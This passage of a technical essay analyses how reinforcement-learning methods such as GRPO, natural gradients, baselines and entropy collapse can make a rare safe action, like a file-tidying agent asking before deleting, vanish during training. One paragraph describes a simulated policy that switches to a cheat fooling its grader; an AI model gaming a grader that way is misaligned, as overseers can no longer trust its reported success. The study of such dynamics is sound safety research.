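GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the speed of both decline and recovery. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a very large group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The algorithm then no longer maximizes the probability of success $p$ but the arcsine of its square root, as Davis and Recht show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). The equation for recovery becomes

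$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}$$

and the time to reach one half is $(1-2p_0)/\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$.

Davis and Recht also analyze rejection sampling, in which the model samples until it finds successful responses and then imitates them. This method maximizes the logarithm of the success probability, so it divides the gradient by $p$ itself. The table gives the recovery time under each rule.

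| Probability of stopping when the reward changes | Plain gradient | Divided by standard deviation | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 100 | 5.1 |

The columns assume equal learning rates, which developers would not use. Comparing values down a column is therefore more informative than comparing them across a row. When stopping is a hundred times rarer, recovery takes about a hundred times as long under the plain gradient, ten times as long under GRPO and less than twice as long under rejection sampling.

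GRPO also speeds up the decline. The probability of an unrewarded action falls roughly as $1/t^2$ instead of $1/(2t)$. After 100 units of $t$, an agent that began by stopping in 30% of attempts would still stop in 0.5% under the plain gradient, but in only 0.01% under GRPO. Of the three rules, only rejection sampling treats decline and recovery differently. While proceeding is the successful action, its probability is close to 1, so dividing the gradient by it changes little and stopping declines about as slowly as under the plain gradient. Recovery takes few updates but many samples, because a model that stops in 0.01% of attempts needs 10,000 rollouts on average to produce one stop to imitate.

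The GRPO column has a similar hidden limitation, because it assumes groups large enough to contain the rare action in its true proportion. The time units also don't convert into training steps for a real language model, because its logits are outputs of shared weights rather than free parameters, and changing those weights affects many responses at once.

### When two actions earn the same

The safe option can also lose when it is fully paid, as Geodesic's toy model illustrated. Let deleting the files at once ($d$) and asking first ($q$) both earn 1, and failing earn 0. Geodesic proves that the ratio between the two probabilities can then only move one way. The logarithm of the ratio $\pi(d)/\pi(q)$ is the difference between the two logits. Both actions have the same advantage $A$, so

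$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(d)}{\pi(q)} = A\,\big(\pi(d) - \pi(q)\big)$$

As long as the agent sometimes fails, $A$ is positive. If deleting at once is more common at the start, the right-hand side is positive and the ratio grows. Deleting at once therefore stays more common, and the right-hand side stays positive. As far as Geodesic knows, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) contains the first proof of this. The paper also proves that every action with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes.

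The proof doesn't establish how fast the ratio of deleting at once to asking first grows. In this example, once deleting is much more common, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of the odds of success. Suppose the agent at first fails half its tasks, deletes at once in 47.5% and asks first in 2.5%, a ratio of 19. By the time it fails only 1% of tasks, about 55 units later, the ratio is about 180, and asking first accounts for 0.6% of its successes instead of 5%. If the agent had failed only 1% of tasks from the start, the ratio would have risen from 19 to about 27 over the same period. Most of the shift therefore happens while the agent is still learning the task, and an agent that already succeeds nearly always is under little pressure to drop one of two equally rewarded actions.

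*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy gradient favors correct responses that are already likely, while imitation evens out their probabilities. If two correct responses have probabilities of 70% and 10%, the policy gradient raises their logits at rates of 0.14 and 0.02. Training on both as examples lowers the first logit at a rate of 0.4 and raises the second at a rate of 0.8, which moves the two responses toward equal probabilities.

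Their measurements on language models are harder to interpret than this comparison. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words, and code became steadily rarer during GRPO training. But reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems at the start, so the models could have shifted toward it simply because it earned more reward. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, code had been the more accurate method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy there rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

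Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the other half of their result, that unrewarded behaviour disappears. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters equally often. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model answer as Alice practically every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, even though the questions were otherwise identical. Here training increased refusal of questions labelled B instead of removing it, because Alice, the character that earned the reward on A, refuses them. Three other models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Since Bob earned nothing on questions labelled A, the experiment doesn't test what happens to equally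 rewarded actions.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is a technical report on a model for Indian languages. It warns that habits from supervised fine-tuning, such as writing a language in its own script, can disappear quickly if no reward covers them, even as scores on reasoning tests improve.

### When a slightly worse action is more common

Exact gradients do eventually find the best action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a bound on how long this takes. With a learning rate of 0.4 and one best action $a^*$, the expected reward after $t$ steps falls short of the maximum by at most

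$$\frac{5}{c_t^2\, t}, \qquad c_t = \min_{s \le t} \pi_s(a^*)$$

where $c_t$ is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. They also showed that this probability never approaches zero, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. No faster rate is possible with the plain gradient. For an unlikely action, though, the constant is enormous. If it starts at 1%, the bound guarantees a shortfall below one half only after 100,000 steps. The bound is pessimistic in the two-action case, where the formula above gives about 135 steps, because it grows with the inverse square of the probability while the true time grows only with the inverse.

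With three actions, the best one can become less likely before it recovers. Mei and colleagues ran an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In a hazardous task, these could stand for asking first, moving the folder to a recycle bin and deleting it. When the initial probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the best action instead started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. The best action became less likely along the way. If the best action had started at 1% and only needed to overtake the second-best, with the same 0.1 difference in reward, it would have taken about 1,350 steps.

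The same delay can protect against a harmful action. In one of Geodesic's simulations, an honest solution earns 0.8 on average because the model can't solve every task, while a cheat that always fools the grader earns 1. When the cheat is rare enough at first, the policy learns the honest solution, then switches to the cheat with more training. In simulations with small samples, some runs found the cheat early, even from starting points that were safe for the same number of steps under the exact gradient.

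Mei and colleagues also analysed the common practice of adding a bonus for policy entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, to the reward. With this bonus, the policy converges exponentially fast, but to a compromise between reward and entropy in which every action keeps some probability. If stopping earns no reward and the only other action earns 1, the probability of stopping would settle at 0.67% with a bonus weight of 0.2 and at 0.0045% with a weight of 0.1, so a weak bonus hardly keeps the action available.

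Tasks with many steps can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of states with at most three actions in each. All actions start equally likely, training can begin in any state, and the gradient is exact. The number of steps needed to come within 0.07 of the best average value is still at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

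Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. The time grows so quickly because learning in one state depends on learning in others. The learning time for each main state is at least roughly that of the main state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a learning time of 1,000 steps becomes about 32,000 two main states later and 5.6 million two after that.

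This is consistent with the $1/t$ rate, because the best action's lowest probability can become so small in such a chain that the rate is of no practical help. But Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, and their theorem doesn't show how often real tasks resemble it. A language model that gives one response and receives one reward makes a single decision in this framework, so the result is more relevant to agents that act over many steps.

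A variant called the natural policy gradient avoids the explosion in recovery time. It cancels the factor $\pi(a)$, so each action's logit changes at a rate equal to that action's advantage. In the two-action case, recovery would take 4.6 units of time from 1% and 9.2 from 0.01%. Li and colleagues cite this benefit as a reason for the practical success of PPO, which builds on the natural gradient. Razin and colleagues give reason to doubt that PPO keeps this benefit for language models. They proved that PPO's expected gradient for a prompt equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy has changed little.

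### When all responses earn about the same

Language models choose among an immense number of responses, so the two-action formula doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem of Razin and colleagues, which links a prompt's gradient to the spread of its rewards, does. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$, it says

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma(x)\, \sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

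where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma(x)$ the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the model's weights, and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses. The responses can differ in wording, as long as they earn about the same. An agent with a thousand ways of deleting a folder and almost no tendency to ask first therefore has nearly no gradient, however varied its behaviour looks. In the two-action case the gradient shrinks even faster than the bound requires, in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

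Razin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a set of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had rewards that barely varied and were low on average. Reinforcement learning improved the rewards for these prompts only slightly, and it performed worse relative to supervised finetuning on datasets that contained more of them. It was also slow in controlled experiments designed to rule out insufficient exploration as the cause.

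Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. The optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little to the update compared with the others. A short phase of SFT before reinforcement learning worked best. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. This fits the single-action case, in which the imitation gradient is largest for rare actions.

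GRPO, which appeared the following year, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In the two-action case with a large group, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gradient shrink in proportion to $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The division also changes how much tasks count relative to each other. It multiplies the gradient by 100 for a task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, but only by 2 for a task that it solves half the time.

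Some current recipes also replace groups that provide no learning signal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes training with groups of 16 rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation, and resampling any group whose rewards are all equal. This would help the file-tidying agent only if the new rollouts included a stop, which happens in about one group in 625 when the probability of stopping is 0.01%.

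## How finite sampling misses a rare action

With exact gradients, a safe action that earns the highest reward always recovers eventually, though this may take thousands of steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts per prompt, often 8 or 16, and a group that small usually contains no example of a rare action. The update's effect on the rare action's probability then depends on whether the rollouts in the group earned different rewards.

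### When only the safe option earns a reward

If the file-tidying agent stops in a hazardous task with probability $p$, a group of $N$ rollouts contains no stop with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.01$ and $N = 8$, that probability is 92%. GRPO learns nothing from a group with no stops, and *ExTra* (2026) proves in a lemma that this holds with or without clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Only a KL penalty, if the recipe includes one, still affects the policy.

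*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in actual training. The researchers selected 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates. This could help a little to preserve a safe option such as stopping, if the reference model still stops.

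A group without a stop delays learning but doesn't lower the probability of stopping. If the policy stops 1% of the time, about one in 13 groups of eight samples contains a stop. A lone stop gets a high advantage, so the policy learns in rare, large steps. Between those steps, updates from other tasks keep changing the same weights.

Groups with equal rewards are common and can become more so during training. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, the share of such groups tended to grow as the policy became more deterministic. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't show that such groups cause poor performance, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

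Some training recipes filter out prompts whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Dynamic sampling does this by generating rollouts for more prompts than it needs, which takes a lot of computation. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts how often the model will solve each prompt and keeps those with intermediate predictions. This saves computation, but such a filter would probably skip the hazardous tasks in which the file-tidying agent now almost never stops. The agent would then lose its remaining chances to be rewarded for stopping.

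The starting probability of a safe option therefore matters a great deal. *Mem-π* (2026) trains a model to decide when to generate a memory for an agent and when to output an abstention token. When the token started at about 50%, its rate settled within about 100 training steps. When it started near zero, its rate climbed slowly to about 21% and never matched that of the version that started at about 50%. The model evidently still sampled the token occasionally, perhaps because abstaining took only one token. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a model trained without supervised examples first was similarly slower to learn to handle questions with missing premises, and it ended with a lower score on the same training budget.

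### When another action earns the same reward

Now suppose that asking first and moving the folder to the recycle bin both earn 1, while deleting it earns 0. A group can then contain both rewards even if the agent never asks, so training updates the policy without any evidence about asking.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a rollout earns the reward at all, and $\tau$ the probability that it does so by the rare action. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no example of the rare action is

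$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the probability that no rollout takes the rare action. The formula then subtracts the probability that the group produces no update, which happens when every rollout earns the reward in the common way or every rollout fails. In the table, the agent asks in 1% of attempts, uses the recycle bin in 49% and deletes the folder in 50%, so $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$.

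| Rollouts per group | No update | Update without the rare action | Update with the rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 8 | under 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 64 | practically 0% | 53% | 47% |
| 512 | practically 0% | under 1% | over 99% |

Intermediate group sizes are the most likely to update the policy without sampling the rare action. Groups of eight nearly always produce an update but rarely include the action. The two samples in a pair often earn equal rewards, so the policy doesn't change, while groups of 512 almost always include the action. Rarer actions require larger groups. If the action's probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, groups of 32 would miss it 97% of the time.

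When a group contains no samples of an action, a GRPO update doesn't change that action's logit in a single-state softmax model, because the advantages within a group add up to zero. The action's probability can still fall, because the other logits change and probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the agent uses the recycle bin in 79% of attempts, deletes in 20% and asks in 1%. After a group with six uses of the bin and two deletions, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the probability of asking from 1% to 0.974%. If using the bin and deleting were equally common, their changes would roughly cancel out and asking would stay near 1%, though it would still become less likely relative to using the bin.

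Plyusov and colleagues analyse a slightly different, simplified update, in which a positive average reward also directly lowers the logits of unsampled actions. They prove that the total probability of correct actions can rise while the probability of unsampled correct actions falls. The probability of these unsampled actions doesn't have to fall, because sampled failures also lose probability and some of it goes to them.

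In the 79% example, the exact gradient would lower the probability of asking almost as much, because it already favours the more common of two equally rewarded actions. Sampling adds chance variation, which *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates with three correct tokens that start out equally likely. Exact gradients would keep them equal. Under GRPO, small chance differences in how often each token was sampled grew until one token dominated, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high.

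### A simulation, a maze and a language model

Plyusov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The correct actions together started with 63% of the probability, but nearly all of them had only about 0.006% each. The researchers trained the policy for 1,000 steps with group sizes from 2 to 131,072. The total probability of correct actions rose at every size, but individual correct actions did not always keep their original probability. They kept most of it with small and very large groups, while at intermediate sizes the probability became concentrated on a few actions. Only groups of 131,072 preserved nearly all of the original probability throughout training, and that is far too many rollouts to generate for each prompt of a language model. The worst group sizes depend on the starting probabilities, so the worst size for a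 real model can't be inferred from this simulation.

The maze experiment is closer to a hazardous task in which only stopping earns a reward, because each maze has only one correct path. The researchers trained a small network on example paths and then with GRPO. With groups of eight, it solved 72.2% of new mazes on a single attempt and 73.4% at least once in 256 attempts, so it had practically no chance of finding the path in the remaining mazes. During training, the share of mazes solved at least once in many attempts often fell early and then recovered. This decline is consistent with updates from some mazes lowering the probability of correct paths in others. It can't come from competition between correct paths for the same maze. The final results generally improved with group size, with no dip at intermediate sizes, so the experiment supports only part of the account.

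The dip did appear when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests. The researchers also collected 1,263 correct solutions that the original model was least likely to write. The last column shows how much less likely these solutions became, measured as the average increase in negative log probability per token.

| Rollouts per prompt | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 | Loss on rare solutions |
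|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

With groups of eight, the model became much better at solving problems in one attempt, but it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than before training. A loss of 0.68 means that each token of a rare solution became about half as likely on average, so the exact text of a solution several hundred tokens long became extremely unlikely. The model might still reach the same idea in other words.

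The pattern fits the formula, but it may have other explanations. Groups of two produce fewer updates, so part of their advantage may come from changing the model less. They also gave the lowest accuracy on a single attempt. All of these experiments concern rare correct solutions, not safe options. A model can still solve an equation after losing one of several ways to do it, but an agent may have no substitute for the habit of asking.

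### Giving less weight to easy groups

The remedy that gives F-GRPO its name multiplies all advantages in a group by a focal weight,

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{X}{N}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $X$ is the number of rollouts that earned the reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven successes in eight counts for 0.35 of its usual weight, and a group with one success counts for 0.94. Prompts the model already handles well therefore change the policy less. For groups of eight, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as groups of 32 achieved without it. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 37.3% to 38.6%. Across nine combinations of models and algorithms, the gain in 256 attempts averaged 3.9 percentage points.

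Much of this gain seems to come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to match the average reduction, plain GRPO reached 69.2% in 256 attempts, and it reached 72.0% with a KL penalty. The focal weight still did better than both on a single attempt, but only by about one percentage point.

For the file-tidying agent, the weight would help. In an ordinary task where seven rollouts proceed and one stops, it would reduce the penalty on stopping from −2.65 to −0.94. In a hazardous task where one rollout stops, it would reduce the advantage of stopping only slightly, from +2.65 to +2.47. But nobody has tested this on safe options, and the weight can't restore an action that no rollout takes. If all eight rollouts fail, the weight is 1 and the advantages are still zero. The method also depends on the reward function giving credit for stopping.

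### How quickly an algorithm commits

Bad luck in sampling is harmless if the algorithm eventually tries the other actions again. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced the committal rate to determine when it will. Imagine that the algorithm happens to sample the same action $a$ at every step. Its probability $\pi_t(a)$ may then approach 1, and the committal rate describes how fast:

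$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\,\big[1-\pi_t(a)\big] < \infty\Big\}$$

The rate is 1 if the probability left for all other actions shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

If the committal rate is above 1, a policy may keep sampling one action forever and never try the others. Suppose the other actions together have probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, which is a committal rate of 1. The chance of missing them all for $T$ steps is then $1/(T+1)$, which approaches zero, so one of them will eventually appear. If they have probability $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, a committal rate of 2, the chance of missing them forever is exactly one half. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is certain to find the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition is necessary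 but not sufficient, because an algorithm that never updates its policy has a committal rate of zero and still doesn't learn which action is best.

The plain policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. When it samples an action with reward $r$, it raises that action's logit in proportion to $r\,(1-\pi(a))$, so the steps shrink as the action becomes certain. The natural policy gradient avoids slow recovery under exact gradients, but it raises the sampled action's logit in proportion to $r/\pi(a)$. These steps never fall below a fixed size, so the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. The algorithm has a positive probability of settling permanently on any given action, including the worst.

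*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) had already proved this for two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The proof assumes that the baseline, the number subtracted from the reward to obtain the advantage, is negative. With a baseline of −1, even the action that earns 0 has a positive advantage. The paper also gives a lower bound on the chance of never trying the better action. With a step size of 0.1, an agent that initially stops in 1% of hazardous tasks has at least a 90% chance of never stopping, however long it trains. For an agent that starts at 30%, the bound is only 0.4%. In the paper's simulations of 200 steps, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, and larger step sizes made this more likely.

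Avoiding such failures limits how fast an algorithm can converge. Mei and colleagues showed that if an algorithm commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse one, it can either find the best action with certainty, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than $1/t$, or converge faster with some risk of permanent failure. They suggest that this is why practical algorithms such as PPO give different results with different random seeds, and they recommend training several copies and keeping the best. This remedy is less reliable for preserving a safe option, because selecting by average reward would often keep the wrong copy when a cautious and an incautious agent differ by only 0.003.

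### What a baseline changes

Researchers usually justify baselines on the grounds that they reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Chung and colleagues compared pairs of baselines that produced the same variance, one above and one below a common midpoint. With the lower baseline, most sampled actions appeared good, so the policy quickly committed to whichever ones it had sampled. With the higher baseline, most appeared poor, and the policy kept sampling alternatives.

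They also constructed a case with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 in which the minimum-variance baseline can fail because it can fall below 0.7, after which every sample of the second-best action makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 always favours the best action and guarantees success, despite its higher variance, but choosing one requires knowing roughly the best action's reward. In a simulated four-room building with the most valuable goal in the farthest room, agents with low baselines likewise became deterministic earlier and often got stuck. One setting produced agents that reached no goal.

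A more practical baseline is the current policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up by Mei and colleagues, proved that this baseline lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. As the probability of one action approaches 1, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so that action's advantage shrinks toward zero. With suitable step sizes, the algorithm then converges to the best action with probability 1, even though the variance of its updates remains unbounded.

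| Algorithm | Committal rate for worse actions | Result with sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | Finds the best action eventually |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | Infinite | Can lock onto a worse action |
| Natural gradient, average reward as baseline | 1 | Finds the best action eventually |
| Natural gradient, baseline between the best and second-best reward | 0 | Finds the best action, and quickly |

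Convergence can take a very long time. In a simulation in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best had 0.95, with large random variation. The policy initially chose the second-best action with 88% probability and took about eight million steps to move away from it. The proof also assumes that the algorithm has access to the true average reward, which has to be estimated in real training.

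Later work strengthened the guarantee for the plain gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that it finds the best action with probability one, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers some policies whose actions share parameters, which are closer to real networks but still far from a language model.

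These proofs don't cover GRPO, but the definition suggests that its committal rate is zero when rewards contain no noise, because if every rollout takes the same action, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In a hazardous task on its own, where only stopping earns a reward, every update raises the probability of stopping, so GRPO can't permanently prevent it. Training may still end before any rollout stops, and updates from other tasks can lower the probability of stopping in the meantime.

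Chung and colleagues propose a more direct solution, sampling from a different policy that tries every action often enough. Each update then corrects for the altered probabilities. With this correction, the natural gradient finds the best action under any bounded baseline, provided the minimum probability of each action falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. For the file-tidying agent, this could mean forcing a fixed share of rollouts to stop.

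Forcing the action into the sample may not be enough for a language model. *RULE* (2025) trains models to refuse questions about a chosen topic. One variant skipped the preparatory refusal training. It instead used a system prompt to elicit refusals during the initial sampling, then removed the prompt for the rest of reinforcement learning. The resulting models refused too rarely and were poor at distinguishing questions they should refuse from those they should answer. *RULE* suggests that without the prompt, the model treated the refusals as arbitrary variations in its output.

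## Entropy collapse and the loss of low-probability tokens

Finite sampling can remove one action from one kind of task. During RLVR, a language model's whole policy can also narrow, and unlikely tokens then become rarer whether or not they did any harm. This matters because a safe response often begins with an unlikely token, such as "Wait" or "I cannot". Researchers track the narrowing through policy entropy. At a single position in the text it is

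$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For a whole model, researchers average it over the positions in sampled responses.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the decline and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy $R$ followed the curve $R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so it approached $b-a$ as entropy approached zero. The formula, fitted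 to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an error of about one percentage point.

Cui and colleagues warn that the curve may not be universal, and later work supports this. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. The model kept its entropy and still scored higher on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, than one trained without the bonus. They also found that training on mathematics lowered entropy on other kinds of prompts, though by less, so narrowing can reach situations that training never included.

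### One token through an update

Suppose the file-tidying agent begins its response with "Deleting" in 90% of attempts, "Moving" in 8% and "Wait" in 2%. The entropy at this position is 0.375. The table gives the effect of one sampled token in a single-state softmax model with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Sampled token | Advantage | Probability of "Wait" afterwards | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
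| "Deleting" | +1 | 1.98% | −0.004 |
| "Wait" | +1 | 2.39% | +0.028 |
| "Wait" | −1 | 1.67% | −0.026 |
| "Deleting" | −1 | 2.02% | +0.004 |

The token "Wait" can lose probability when it isn't sampled, as any action can, but it loses more when it appears in a response that scores below average. GRPO assigns every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalizes "Wait" fully even if the mistake came a hundred tokens later.

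The signs in the last column follow from the softmax. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big(\log\pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\big)$$

If an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, the entropy changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\log\pi(a)+\mathcal{H}\big)\,\Delta z_a$$

The average of $\log\pi(a)$ under the policy is $-\mathcal{H}$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above that average. The sum is therefore a covariance:

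$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Under the exact policy gradient, the change in a token's logit, $\Delta z_a$, is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage, so entropy falls when training mostly raises the logits of tokens that are already likely and lowers those of unlikely tokens.

Cui and colleagues tracked both sides of this relation while training Qwen2.5-7B and found that they moved together. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. For the file-tidying agent, this suggests that most of the narrowing would come from ordinary tasks, which the agent already handles well.

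The covariance estimate is much less accurate for individual changes in entropy. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the estimate and measured changes in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Their own estimate, which accounts for the entropy at each position, reached 0.39. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives an additional term that matters whenever positive and negative advantages don't cancel out. The covariance seems to explain why entropy falls over a whole run, but it can't reliably predict how entropy changes at one position.

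### Which updates drive the collapse

Jin and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Hao and colleagues tested this directly and found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained on only the successful responses and stayed high when they trained on only the failed ones. In their explanation, most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding them concentrates the policy, while penalizing them spreads it out.

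This explanation is incomplete, because the difference would not arise under the exact gradient. Giving every response the same advantage has no expected effect, so strengthening successful responses and weakening failed ones move the policy in the same direction on average. The difference must come from how training is done in practice, such as with small samples, clipping or repeated updates on one batch. The difference resembles Chung and colleagues' result that a policy commits sooner when most of its sampled actions appear good.

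Clipping restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. With the usual limit of 0.2, an update stops strengthening a rewarded token once its probability is 20% higher than when the model sampled it. A token at 1% stops at 1.2%, while a token at 90% cannot reach its limit of 108%. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, entropy no longer collapsed. When they instead loosened the lower limit, which let penalized tokens fall further, entropy collapsed more than in any of their other clipping variants.

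Repeated updates on the same batch also speed up the decline in entropy, according to both Jin and colleagues and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But entropy can collapse without them. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with eight updates per batch and another with one. In both, entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

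Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as an imbalance between increases and decreases in entropy. They estimate the effect of every sampled token on entropy, add up the increases and decreases separately, and find that the decreases are far larger early in training. In the table above, a rewarded "Deleting" and a penalized "Wait" both count as decreases, although only the penalty on "Wait" acts on the cautious token directly.

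### Bonuses and balancing

Cui and colleagues found that an entropy bonus, the traditional remedy for entropy collapse, was hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy rise uncontrollably, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not improve accuracy over other methods. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

Cui and colleagues found that a few tokens had extreme covariance: at the first training step, the average was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a smaller model. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, while their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a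 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

These methods might protect a penalized "Wait". The covariance score multiplies a token's log-probability by its advantage, both measured relative to their averages. If entropy averages 0.25, even a token with probability 1 has a log-probability only 0.25 above average, so with groups of eight a rewarded token can score at most about 0.66. Clip-Cov considers only scores between 1 and 5, so it would mostly select unlikely tokens in below-average responses. For example, a "Wait" with a probability of 2% and an advantage of −1 would score 3.7. But Clip-Cov excludes only about 2 in 10,000 tokens, so most penalties on such tokens would remain.

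Xu and colleagues rebalance all updates instead. If the increases in entropy add up to $U$ and the decreases to $D$, their method, OPEFO, calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

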